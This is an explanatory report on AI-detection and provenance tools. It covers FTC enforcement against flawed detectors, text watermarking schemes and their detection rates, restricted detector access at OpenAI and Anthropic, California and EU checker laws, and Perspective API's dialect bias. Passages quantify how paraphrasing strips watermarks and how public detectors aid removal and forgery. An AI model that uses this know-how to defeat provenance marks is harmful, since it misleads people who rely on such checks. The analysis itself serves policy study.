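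Rite Aid's employees and customers found the errors. Staff recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, but they logged no outcome for about two-thirds of all alerts, so nobody could calculate what share were correct. Shoppers complained of public accusations and racial profiling. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

Rite Aid had not promised anyone that the system was accurate, so the FTC called its conduct unfair, rather than deceptive, under Section 5. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Rite Aid had told its staff to keep the system secret, so shoppers could hardly avoid it.

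The settlement the FTC announced in December 2023 bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company must delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If it uses such a system again, it must tell people when it adds them to a database or acts against them because of an alert, and answer their complaints in writing. The terms the FTC listed do not require Rite Aid to pay or contact people whom staff had already searched or thrown out.

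The FTC's reasoning in the Rite Aid case would also apply to an employer that fires writers because of a detector it has never checked. That reasoning is less useful to students, because the FTC Act generally covers for-profit businesses, and most universities are public or nonprofit.

### What the FTC can't easily reach

In all three cases the FTC acted years after the product came into use. Workado stopped advertising 98% accuracy in June 2024, 14 months before the order became final. Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition about three years before the FTC sued. According to StateScoop, the FTC began investigating Evolv in October 2023, after schools had signed the last of the contracts they could later cancel. An order can prevent further false claims, but by then institutions have already acted on many of the product's flags.

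The FTC can also act more easily against a false accuracy figure than against a bad tool. OpenAI's 2023 classifier was inaccurate by the company's own published figures, so the agency had no inflated accuracy claim to challenge. A vendor that publishes no figures is at even less risk, as long as its advertising doesn't imply that the tool works well. Workado could obey its order by selling the same students' model with no accuracy claim. The deception standard discourages false labels but doesn't require a label, and a vendor with poor results may prefer to say nothing.

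Enforcement also depends on what the agency's leaders want to pursue. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the agency cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could produce fake product reviews. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) notes that Ferguson and one other commissioner made the decision while the other three seats were empty. They concluded that the facts alleged against Rytr did not amount to a violation, and that a technology's potential for misuse was not enough to condemn it.

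The Rytr decision threatens cases like Rite Aid's more than cases like Workado's. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will demand evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. Rite Aid's records contained plenty of such evidence, but a company that keeps no records of its false positives would be harder to charge. But the FTC finalised the Workado order a month after the Action Plan came out, and when it cancelled the Rytr order, it said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

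In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". As of early December 2026, the agency appears not to have reopened the Workado or Evolv orders, or to have brought a case against another seller of AI-text detectors. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the agency has also proposed a policy under which companies that alter their models' outputs to comply with state AI laws could be deceiving consumers.

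People harmed by a false flag can still sue, as Orion Newby did. International Business Times' *AI Flagged Doritos Bag As Gun With 90% Confidence* (2026) reports that four Maryland students are suing after an AI gun alert led police to detain them outside their high school. An independent investigation found that someone had cancelled the alert before anyone called the police, so the software's mistake was only one cause.

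## Text watermarks and restricted detectors

Turnitin, Pangram and the other detector companies have to judge a text by how it reads, because they had no part in generating it. A company that runs a language model can instead mark the text during generation and test for the mark later. The test requires the company's secret key, so the company decides who can run it. OpenAI and Anthropic announced text watermarks in 2026, and both limit their detectors to users they approve.

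### How the mark gets into the text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. A watermark changes how the software makes that pick. The scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published in 2023 has four steps:

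1. The software feeds the secret key and the preceding token into a function. The output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses the output to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens.
3. It raises the probability of every green token a little, then picks the next token.
4. It makes a new split for the token after that.

The split keeps changing, so a token that is green after one word may be red after another, and readers don't see the model favouring particular words.

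Raising the green tokens' probabilities slightly distorts the model's writing. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, proposed a method that avoids this. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token, then picks the candidate with the largest value of *r* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's probability for that token. A likely token can be picked with a middling *r*, but an unlikely one needs an *r* very close to 1. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is picked exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify. With any one key, though, the picked tokens tend to have high values of *r*, which someone with the key can check.

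### How the detector tests for it

The detector for the green-token scheme repeats the split at every position and counts how many tokens are green. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person who doesn't know the key will choose green tokens about half the time, so 400 tokens of human writing should contain about 200 green ones. The chance of 224 or more is just under 1%. A company can therefore get a false positive rate of about 1% by setting its threshold at 224, without testing the detector on human writing. Aaronson's method allows the same calculation. Its detector adds up −log(1 − *r*) over the text, and *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact distribution of that total for unmarked text.

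Unlike a classifier's measured false positive rate, the rate calculated for a watermark detector holds for both second-language students and novelists, because people who have never seen the key can match it only by chance. The calculation can fail on repetitive text, where a detector that doesn't skip repeats counts the same chance match many times.

The detection rate has no such guarantee. Suppose the watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 60%, and the three preceding tokens, instead of one, determine which tokens are green. Changing a token then removes the signal at its own position and the next three. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, about 66% of positions keep their signal (0.9⁴), and if they replace 25%, about 32% do.

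| Text | Green tokens needed to flag it | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 117 | 69% |
| 400 tokens | 224 | 95% |
| 400 tokens, 10% replaced | 224 | 61% |
| 400 tokens, 25% replaced | 224 | 14% |
| 400 tokens, with a real choice at only 30% of positions | 224 | 12% |

The last row represents mathematics, code or a list of facts. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Newton's *Principia* in which the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot influence the choice of word.

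A company can also choose a lower false positive rate, but the detector will then miss more watermarked texts. At 1 in 10,000, the rate Pangram reports for its classifier, the detector in this example would catch 60% of watermarked texts of 400 tokens and more than 99% of those of 1,000 tokens.

### The watermark OpenAI withheld

By 2024 OpenAI had built a text watermark and a detector for it, but it released neither. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* describes two of the concerns, that people could get round the mark and that it might do more harm to non-native writers of English. The Wall Street Journal also reported a commercial reason. Nearly 30% of the users OpenAI surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked their text.

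A watermark detector could be right every time and still harm second-language writers. If a student wrote an essay and asked ChatGPT to correct the English, a teacher might take the watermark as proof of cheating. This concern differs from the bias that Liang and colleagues found in 2023 in detectors that mistook human prose for AI text.

A company has the strongest commercial reason not to watermark its text when its rivals don't watermark theirs. A law that covers every provider greatly weakens that reason, which may help explain why OpenAI released a text watermark only after the EU began to require machine-readable marks in August 2026.

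### textGrain

OpenAI announced the new watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" and sets out a phased release. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, over the following weeks, OpenAI would begin marking text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex by default for eligible users in the EU. ChatGPT's text would stay unmarked elsewhere, but API customers in any country could switch the watermark on for some models.

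Only researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, and OpenAI decides case by case. The detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, but doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation. OpenAI said it was keeping the tool off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an interview with Xiang Li, the lead author of OpenAI's technical report, describes OpenAI's tests on edited 400-token passages. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. These figures are close to those in the table above,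 although textGrain uses a different scheme.

The 17% detection rate makes a negative result almost useless when someone may have edited the text. Finding no mark in an unedited 400-token passage reduces the odds that it came from a marked OpenAI model by a factor of about 20. If a quarter of the words have been changed, the same result lowers those odds by only about 16%. A positive result is still informative. If 10% of passages are marked, 91% of flags on unedited 400-token passages would be correct, as would 65% of flags on passages with a quarter of the words changed.

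textGrain also limits how far the key can influence each choice. In Aaronson's method the key settles every choice completely, so the same prompt can produce the same answer each time. Li explained the alternative to 樊 with a sentence about the weather in which the model would write "warm" or "cold" with equal probability. Half of the keys raise "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. Over all keys the two words remain equally likely, but any one key leaves a tilt that the detector can look for. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy, a measure of randomness, and a 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the mark uses up 12% of the randomness in that choice. textGrain sets a budget for this cost.

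textGrain's design seems to make its mark more fragile. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) studied very long texts in which edits leave the mark at only some positions. In a text of *n* tokens, *n*⁻ᵃ is the share of positions that keep the mark, and *n*⁻ᵇ is the chance that the model departs from its most likely token. They proved that a detector can find a mark made by Aaronson's method when 2*a* + *b* < 1, but one made by the basic form of textGrain only when 2*a* + 2*b* < 1. If the model is about 97.5% sure of each token in a 10,000-token text, Aaronson's mark would be detectable if more than about 6% of positions kept it, and textGrain's only if more than about 40% did. These figures ignore constants, which matter in practice. The difference between the two methods disappears when the model has plenty of choice at every step.

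Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also built a toy scheme that preserves just as much randomness and remains detectable where textGrain does not, so the weakness comes from textGrain's design rather than from how much randomness it preserves. Experiments also suggest this. When Milis and colleagues changed 10% of the words in texts marked by Aaronson's method, the detector missed fewer than 2% of them, even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But they used a small open model whose text is probably easier to watermark than that of OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including Google's, but according to Rijo it published no comparison figures.

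### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because, it says, it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 carry the watermark from the start, and that the company is adding it to older ones. An American student who pastes an answer from a new Claude model into an essay may therefore include a watermark, which wouldn't happen with ChatGPT.

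Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google uses in its Gemini models. The software draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, using scores derived from the key to decide each match. To see whether this made the writing worse, Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users, compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with everyone else's, and found no statistically significant difference. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, points out that the method can't be harmless when a developer sets a model to always choose its most likely token. That setting leaves no random pick for the key to replace, so the company must either leave the text unmarked or override the setting.

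Anthropic warns that a mark shows only that text "may have been processed by Claude". Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, objects that Claude's watermark covers proofread text, even though the EU rule exempts minor editing such as grammar correction. This overstates the problem for light corrections, because Anthropic says the mark may be too sparse to detect if Claude changes only a few commas and verb endings. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so an essay that a person wrote in Portuguese and had Claude translate is marked as thoroughly as one Claude invented.

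Anthropic's detector is in private preview, and *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists who can have access: regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. The list is broader than OpenAI's and includes the institutions most likely to use a result against an individual. Anthropic's public explanation of the watermark gives no detection rate or false positive rate. A university with access would have the company's warning about what a mark means, but not the figures it needs to estimate how likely a flag is to be correct.

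### Who should be able to check

Aaronson told Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule*, that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. A study for the European Commission (2026) lists five criteria for a good marking technique, including how easily people can check for a mark and interpret the result correctly.

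Mike Masnick objects to the marking itself in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). He uses AI to review and edit articles but not to write them, and argues that a watermark reduces all uses to one question, "did this use AI at all." People hostile to AI could then accuse those who use it responsibly. In *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), Waters reports similar worries among people who use Claude for editing, translation or formatting.

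The public doesn't have a detector, though Masnick writes as though the accusers already had one. For now, Masnick's argument supports restricting detectors more than it supports leaving text unmarked. Better accuracy wouldn't remove the concern, because the flags Masnick fears would be correct.

OpenAI's own reasons for restricting its detector are less convincing. OpenAI can make false positives as rare as it likes, at least for long texts, by raising the detection threshold. Missed watermarks are a bigger problem, but a text checker could report a negative result as inconclusive, as OpenAI's public checker for images and audio already does.

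Another reason Li gave 樊 was that anyone with unlimited access could keep rewriting a text until the detector stopped finding the mark. Milis and colleagues, who work at Meta and the University of Maryland, measured how much a public detector would help someone trying to remove a watermark. In one test with Aaronson's method, rephrasing a text without access to a detector removed the mark 70% of the time. With a detector that gave only a yes or no result, the figure rose to 81%. Restricting the detector therefore gives the watermark some protection, but in this test most attempts to remove the mark succeeded without one.

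Forgery is a more serious risk. If outsiders can put a company's mark into text its model didn't generate, they can blame the company, or a person, for something neither produced. Forgeries succeeded at most about 1% of the time when the detector answered only yes or no, but up to 79% of the time, depending on the watermark, when it revealed a score for every token. *DHMark* (2026) therefore distinguishes public detection from public verifiability, in which anyone can check a mark but only the issuer can create one.

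Milis and colleagues propose a compromise with two keys. The software picks one at random for each token, and the company publishes one key and keeps the other secret. Anyone can then test for half of the watermark. Someone who uses the public test to remove or forge the watermark will disturb the public half more than the secret half, and the company can detect the imbalance. In the experiments, this caught most of the successful forgeries.

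Keeping the whole key secret also forces the public to trust the company's word about which texts are its own, as *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) points out. A company could sell unmarked text to selected customers, and publishing the detector wouldn't prevent that.

Even when labs restrict access to their own detectors, teachers and editors can buy one from Turnitin, Pangram or a company like Workado. The best commercial detectors find AI text at least as well as a watermark does. Pangram missed very few AI passages in Jabarian and Imas's test, and it covers text from many companies' models. textGrain's detector misses a fifth of 200-token passages and recognises only OpenAI's watermark. Opening textGrain's detector to everyone would not make commercial detectors obsolete, though it might draw some people away from the carelessly made ones.

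A watermark test would be most useful as a second check on a classifier's flag, because the two make different kinds of mistake. A student whose natural style resembles AI writing may trigger one classifier after another, but is no more likely than other honest students to fail a watermark test. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of honest students and the watermark test is set to do the same, about 1 honest student in 10,000 would fail both. Passing the watermark test wouldn't prove a student innocent, since the text could have come from another company's model, from ChatGPT outside the EU, or from a watermarked answer that the student had reworded.

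The present restrictions don't limit the test to that use, and they exclude the person with the most at stake. Under Anthropic's rules, a university can apply to check an essay for Claude's mark, but the student who wrote it has no access to the detector, so they can't test earlier drafts or find out whether a permitted translation was enough to trigger the flag. Anthropic could keep the detector closed to the public and still require approved institutions to share each result with the person it concerns and to test that person's drafts on request.

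## Public checking tools required by law in California and the EU

OpenAI and Anthropic limit their text detectors to approved users, but anyone can use a free web page to check an image or audio clip for OpenAI's marks. OpenAI opened that page in May 2026, less than three months before California and the EU began requiring such tools.

### From a classifier to a public checker

After withdrawing its text classifier in July 2023, OpenAI considered three ways of identifying images from its generator DALL·E 3: signed metadata, watermarks and a classifier. In a case study for the Partnership on AI, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it chose the classifier because people could easily remove the other two. It also cited a concern that people were relying on the text classifier for "consequential decisions" despite its stated limits, which adds to the account of the 2023 withdrawal in its FAQ for educators.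 OpenAI gave no examples of such decisions, but it concluded that users may ignore the limits of any such tool, and it planned to give the image classifier only to trusted testers.

OpenAI published figures from its own tests when it invited applications in May 2024. The classifier estimated the likelihood that DALL·E 3 had made an image. It caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images made without AI, but it also flagged 5% to 10% of images from other AI models. If a newsroom checked 1,000 images, including 10 from DALL·E 3 and 100 from other models, the classifier would flag about 10 DALL·E 3 images, 5 to 10 from other models and 4 made without AI. Roughly four in five flagged images would be AI-made, but at most about half would come from DALL·E 3.

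OpenAI's public checker of May 2026 looks for the C2PA metadata and the watermark that the company adds to its images. The watermark, the image version of Google DeepMind's SynthID, carries less information than the metadata but is more likely to survive a screenshot. On 31 July, OpenAI extended the checker to audio, which carries only a watermark, and let developers build the checker into their own software.

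OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, explains that the software reports on each mark separately and gives no overall verdict. Metadata counts as detected only if its signature is valid, it names OpenAI as the issuer and it records that AI generated the content. A photograph with valid credentials from a camera maker therefore gets the result "not detected", although the software may still name the issuer.

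### What an empty result means

A classifier can score any image because it analyzes the picture itself, but a checker that looks for marks has nothing to score when it finds none. As with text watermarks, the content may come from another company's model or have lost its marks in editing. An image may also come from an OpenAI model that predates the marks. To turn a result of "no mark" into a probability, OpenAI would have to know how many of its images in circulation have lost their marks and how many images come from other generators.

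Suppose AI made 20% of the images on a website, a quarter of those came from OpenAI, and half of OpenAI's still carry a mark. The checker would find a mark in 2.5% of all images, and AI would have made about 18% of the rest (17.5 out of every 97.5). An empty result would thus lower the chance that AI made an image only from 20% to about 18%, so OpenAI is right to treat it as inconclusive rather than as proof that a photograph is real.

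Finding a mark is much stronger evidence, but a watermark check can still make mistakes. OpenAI published error rates for an earlier classifier that only approved testers could use, but neither its announcement of the public checker nor the checker's developer guide gives a detection rate or a false positive rate.

People can also misread a correct result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 1000* (2026) describes how someone can run a real photograph through an AI system that adds a watermark and changes nothing else. A checker would correctly detect the watermark, and viewers might then dismiss a genuine picture as fake. OpenAI warns on a help page that a result doesn't confirm that content is accurate, that it is in its proper context, or who made it.

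Google offers a similar check in its Gemini chatbot, where a user can upload an image or video and ask whether AI made it. According to a comparison by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026), Gemini's SynthID check works only on content from Google's own tools. Gemini can also read C2PA metadata, which may identify another company's product. The EBU found that the SynthID check missed a Google-made image when someone had photographed it on a screen.

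### California's detection tool and its replacement

California's governor signed the AI Transparency Act, *Senate Bill No. 942* (California Legislature, 2024), in September 2024. It required any company whose generative AI system had more than a million monthly users to offer a free "AI detection tool" for the system's own images, video and audio. An earlier version, *CA SB942* (California Legislature), had also covered text. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (California Legislature, 2025) later postponed the act's start date from January to 2 August 2026.

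In 2024 a writer for Techdirt pointed out that OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector for low accuracy, and asked why a legal requirement would lead a less careful company to make a less harmful detector. The objection is strong against text classifiers, which the final law doesn't require, but weaker against tools that read marks, because a photograph is very unlikely to contain OpenAI's signed metadata by accident. However, a company could meet the requirement with a checker that misses most of the images its own system generated.

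On 30 September 2026, the governor signed SB 1000, a rewrite of the 2024 act, and it took effect immediately. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that the earlier act no longer described the leading marking methods accurately, and that visible labels imply anything unlabelled is authentic. The main changes to the tool appear in the text published by CalMatters (2026) and in a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

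| | SB 942 | SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the tool | AI detection tool | Disclosure verification tool |
| Who must offer one | Providers with over 1 million monthly users | Providers of any generative AI system open to the public in California |
| Edits the tool must reveal | All | All except minor ones, such as cropping |
| Someone else's tool | Not mentioned | Allowed if it meets the same rules |
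| Grounds for limiting access | Security of the AI system | Security, or malicious use of the tool |
| Visible label | Provider must offer the option | No requirement |
| Price and access | Free and public | Unchanged |
| User feedback on efficacy | Provider must collect it | Unchanged |
| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation | Unchanged |

The new name, "disclosure verification", is better than "detection tool". Someone who hears that a detection tool found nothing may conclude that a picture is real, whereas the new name at least suggests that the tool checks for a disclosure. The legal duty has hardly changed, though. The tool must still let users assess whether the provider's system made the content, and a tool that reads marks can't do that once the marks are gone.

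Under the feedback rule, providers must collect feedback on how well the tool works and use what is relevant in "any attempt to improve" it, but they don't have to attempt an improvement or publish the feedback. Users who get an empty result usually don't know where the image came from, so they can't easily tell whether the tool missed it. The industry group TechNet complained that the June draft relied too heavily on user feedback while restricting the operational data that companies need to improve their tools.

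SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as software that speaks for people who have lost their voices, until January 2029. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, had warned that marking this speech as AI-generated would misrepresent a person's own words and could reveal a disability. After the exemption ends, the hidden mark must identify the system as assistive. This should reduce the misrepresentation, but it seems to make revealing a disability more likely, because anyone could find the information with a free checker.

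### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act covers text as well as images, video and audio. It requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must work reliably, withstand alteration and be compatible with other systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", which depends on the kind of content, what marking costs and how far the technology has advanced. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

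Under the feasibility clause, the law does not require a tool that no company can build, and the duty becomes stricter as methods improve. The clause also makes a poor checker hard to challenge, because a regulator who finds that a tool misses half of a company's images must still show that the company could reasonably have done better.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, turns Article 50(2) into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show regulators that their own measures are adequate. Regulators can still investigate whether a signatory's tools work. The 95 signatories to the section for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem*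 (2026) endorses the Code but calls provenance "a nascent field" and asks for flexibility about the limits of current techniques.

Signatories must usually add both signed metadata and a watermark to images, audio and video, and provide a free way to check for each mark. If the general public may see the content, the checker must be open to them too, with a temporary exception for watermarks in plain text. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups must always have free access with no limit on volume.

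The Code makes "forensic" detectors, which look for signs of AI without relying on a mark, optional. Its drafters judged them too immature to satisfy Article 50(2), and signatories may restrict them to expert users. OpenAI's 2024 image classifier would count as a forensic detector.

An earlier draft required checkers to give results "with confidence scores", according to PYMNTS. The final text instead requires them to indicate whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or forensic analysis, which is more useful to a reader than a score whose meaning they would have to guess. Users can also download a signed, time-stamped record of a result with a code that identifies the exact file. Someone accused on the basis of a check could use this record to show what the checker reported and when, even if the company later updated the checker.

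### Accuracy, error rates and withdrawal

Neither law sets a minimum accuracy for a checker. SB 1000 comes closest by requiring the hidden mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. A mark could meet that standard while the tool that reads it made frequent mistakes. The EU Code calls for a "high level of reliability" and "low error rates" but gives no number for either.

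The Code is much more specific about testing. Signatories must measure how well their checker finds marks in unaltered content, and how its accuracy varies with the content's length, size and subject. They must include unmarked content, to show how often the checker wrongly finds a mark, and as far as possible test on data not used to develop the AI system. They must also test the marks against common changes such as cropping, compression and screenshots, and against deliberate attempts to remove or copy them. These results, if published, would provide most of the information a good accuracy label needs.

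The Code requires signatories to "report" their measurements but doesn't specify to whom, and it doesn't require them to publish any. Regulators can ask for a company's compliance documents. SB 1000 doesn't require providers to measure error rates at all. A journalist who uses a legally required checker may therefore have less information about its accuracy than a teacher had about OpenAI's 2023 text classifier.

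Even published results would be hard to compare. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the field has no common benchmarks yet, so companies will rely on their own tests. One company could crop its test images by 5% and another by 50%. The Code's glossary also defines "error rate" as the probability of misclassifying content as AI-generated, which leaves out marks that a tool fails to detect. The testing rules do cover these misses, but a company could use the glossary's definition in its publicity and make its tool look more accurate than it is.

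Both laws make it difficult to withdraw a failing checker. In California, a provider that took its tool offline without a substitute could owe $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. OpenAI could afford that, but many of the small companies that SB 1000 newly covers could not. A provider can lawfully remove its own tool if it directs users to another company's tool that reads its marks and meets the law's other requirements. It can also limit access for security reasons or to prevent malicious use, but not because the tool is inaccurate.

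The EU Code lets a signatory retire a checker only if it provides a replacement with "the same or better detection capabilities" that can still read older marks. A company that stops offering a checker without replacing it, for example because the company is closing, must give the tool to regulators. A signatory therefore couldn't simply remove a required checker, as OpenAI did with its text classifier in 2023.

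The restriction makes sense because if OpenAI withdrew its only watermark checker, only people with the key could read the marks already in circulation. When it withdrew its classifier, teachers could use another company's. But the rule seems to be written for checkers that work. If a checker wrongly flags too many photographs, the best replacement might flag fewer of them but miss more AI images, and the Code doesn't make clear whether that counts as "the same or better".

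A leaked key would be a harder case. Hof (2026) explains in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* that anyone with the key can remove a watermark or add one to human work. After a leak, a positive result might come from a forged watermark, and the checker could discredit genuine pictures for as long as it stayed online. California's security exception might let the provider suspend public access. The EU Code requires companies to correct shortcomings that they or others identify, but it has no explicit rule for suspending a checker in an emergency. The provisions on checkers in both texts also do not require a company to tell past users that their results may have been wrong.

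### Early gaps and the problem of separate checkers

Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that some companies still had no detection tool 16 days after SB 942 took effect. Other tools were incomplete. The EBU found that OpenAI's checker couldn't handle video, so journalists were testing screenshots from clips instead. California's law covers video, so the omission would breach it for any video generator that OpenAI offered to the public there.

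OpenAI's limits on automated checks may also conflict with the EU Code. OpenAI's developer guide describes "strict rate limits" and says organisations can apply for higher ones, while the Code provides for unlimited requests by journalists and researchers. The Code also encourages rate limits as a defence against attacks, so regulators will have to decide how to reconcile the two provisions.

Meta's checker reads the company's own watermark. In July, Reuters found that it missed some of Meta's AI-generated images after cropping, the EBU reports. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Reuters ran its test before the EU duty began, but cropping is one of the most common edits, and the Code lists it among the ordinary changes that marks should survive where feasible.

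Even if all these tools worked perfectly, someone checking a picture of unknown origin would have to try several. OpenAI's and Meta's checkers each recognise their own company's content, and a preview tool from TikTok covers apps owned by its parent company, ByteDance. OpenAI and Google both use SynthID, but each company's tool checks mainly for its own marks. Nvidia's detector looks for traces of AI in video from any generator and returns a probability, but it is aimed at newsrooms and other businesses. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) had mixed results with the detector's public demo.

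Open models make the problem much larger because many companies can run the same one. Hof imagines 100 companies offering one open model, each with its own secret key. A reader would have to consult 100 checkers to find out whether any of the companies had generated a given text. Sharing the keys would avoid this but carry the same risks as a leak.

The EU Code requires signatories to make their watermark checkers work together by 2 February 2027. They can agree on a standard way to send a file to the right company's checker, add a public signpost to the content showing which checker to use, build a shared service, or use an equally good alternative. A shared service that ran every checker would produce many more false positives than a single checker. If 100 checkers each wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked files and their errors were independent, about 9.5% of those files would get at least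 one false flag. To keep the total at 1%, each checker would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%. A signpost would avoid most of these extra false positives because the service would run only the checker indicated.

From January 2027, California's AB 853 requires large online platforms to look for provenance data in the content they distribute and show it to users, so that people don't have to search for it themselves. The rule covers only data in a widely adopted standard format, so an image that has lost its C2PA metadata may still appear with no information about where it came from.

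## Content classifiers that other systems depend on

Perspective API, the abusive-comment classifier that researchers use most, closes on 31 December 2026 without an official successor. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017, and newspapers, forum software and more than 200 studies have since relied on it. The closure therefore affects many people who never dealt with Jigsaw. The EU Code's restrictions on retiring a provenance checker don't cover classifiers of abusive comments.

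### What a Perspective score means

A website's software sends Perspective a comment and gets back a score from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and scores for related qualities such as insult, threat and profanity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion.

Jigsaw trained the models on comments that paid raters had labelled. ModsysML's *Google*, a software vendor's copy of Perspective's documentation, says that three to ten people rated each comment and that the label was the share who called it toxic. On this account, a score of 0.9 is a prediction that nine in ten readers would call the comment toxic. The score doesn't measure severity, so a crude insult can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

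*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an older document in which Jigsaw described adjusting the scores to a collection of comments that was half toxic. Few real comment sections are that toxic. Suppose a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that collection, or odds of 9 to 1. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean odds of only 9 to 19, or a 32% chance. The two descriptions of the score are hard to reconcile, and a moderator who sees 0.9 can't tell which to apply.

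### Who built on it

Perspective was free, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. The New York Times, Vox Media and the commenting company OpenWeb used it. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how it also spread through other companies' products. Coral, a commenting platform that served nearly 50 publishers in 12 countries, used Perspective to warn people before they posted and to help moderators afterwards. Twitter built it into a tool for developers who wanted to hide replies. A newspaper that chose Coral could therefore depend on Perspective without having evaluated it.

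Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers about Perspective or using it. Eighty-three tested it or compared other systems against it, and 50 used it to measure online discussion. Another 29 used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and 61 used it to evaluate the models or their inputs. The remaining 18 were critiques.

Jigsaw's documentation warned against using Perspective to moderate comments with no human involved or to judge a commenter's character. An early project page from Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". The documentation also suggested thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9 for studying harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering training data, because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. Yet the best-known benchmark built on Perspective, RealToxicityPrompts,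 counts any text scoring above 0.5 as toxic, and the scores themselves don't show whether a user has followed the advice.

### Errors that follow dialect

Soon after the launch, outsiders noticed that words such as "gay" and "black" raised a comment's score. They did so because abusive comments in the training data used them disproportionately often. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw drew up a list of 51 identity terms and added harmless Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data. This worked well for the words on the list, but the same method can't correct the scores of comments written in a dialect, because a dialect can't be reduced to a list of words.

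In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets, about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowd workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. In both, tweets that a separate model identified as probably being in African American English were more likely to have been labelled offensive or abusive. The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive African American English tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. For the second, which wrongly labelled tweets as abusive, the rates were 26% and 4.5%.

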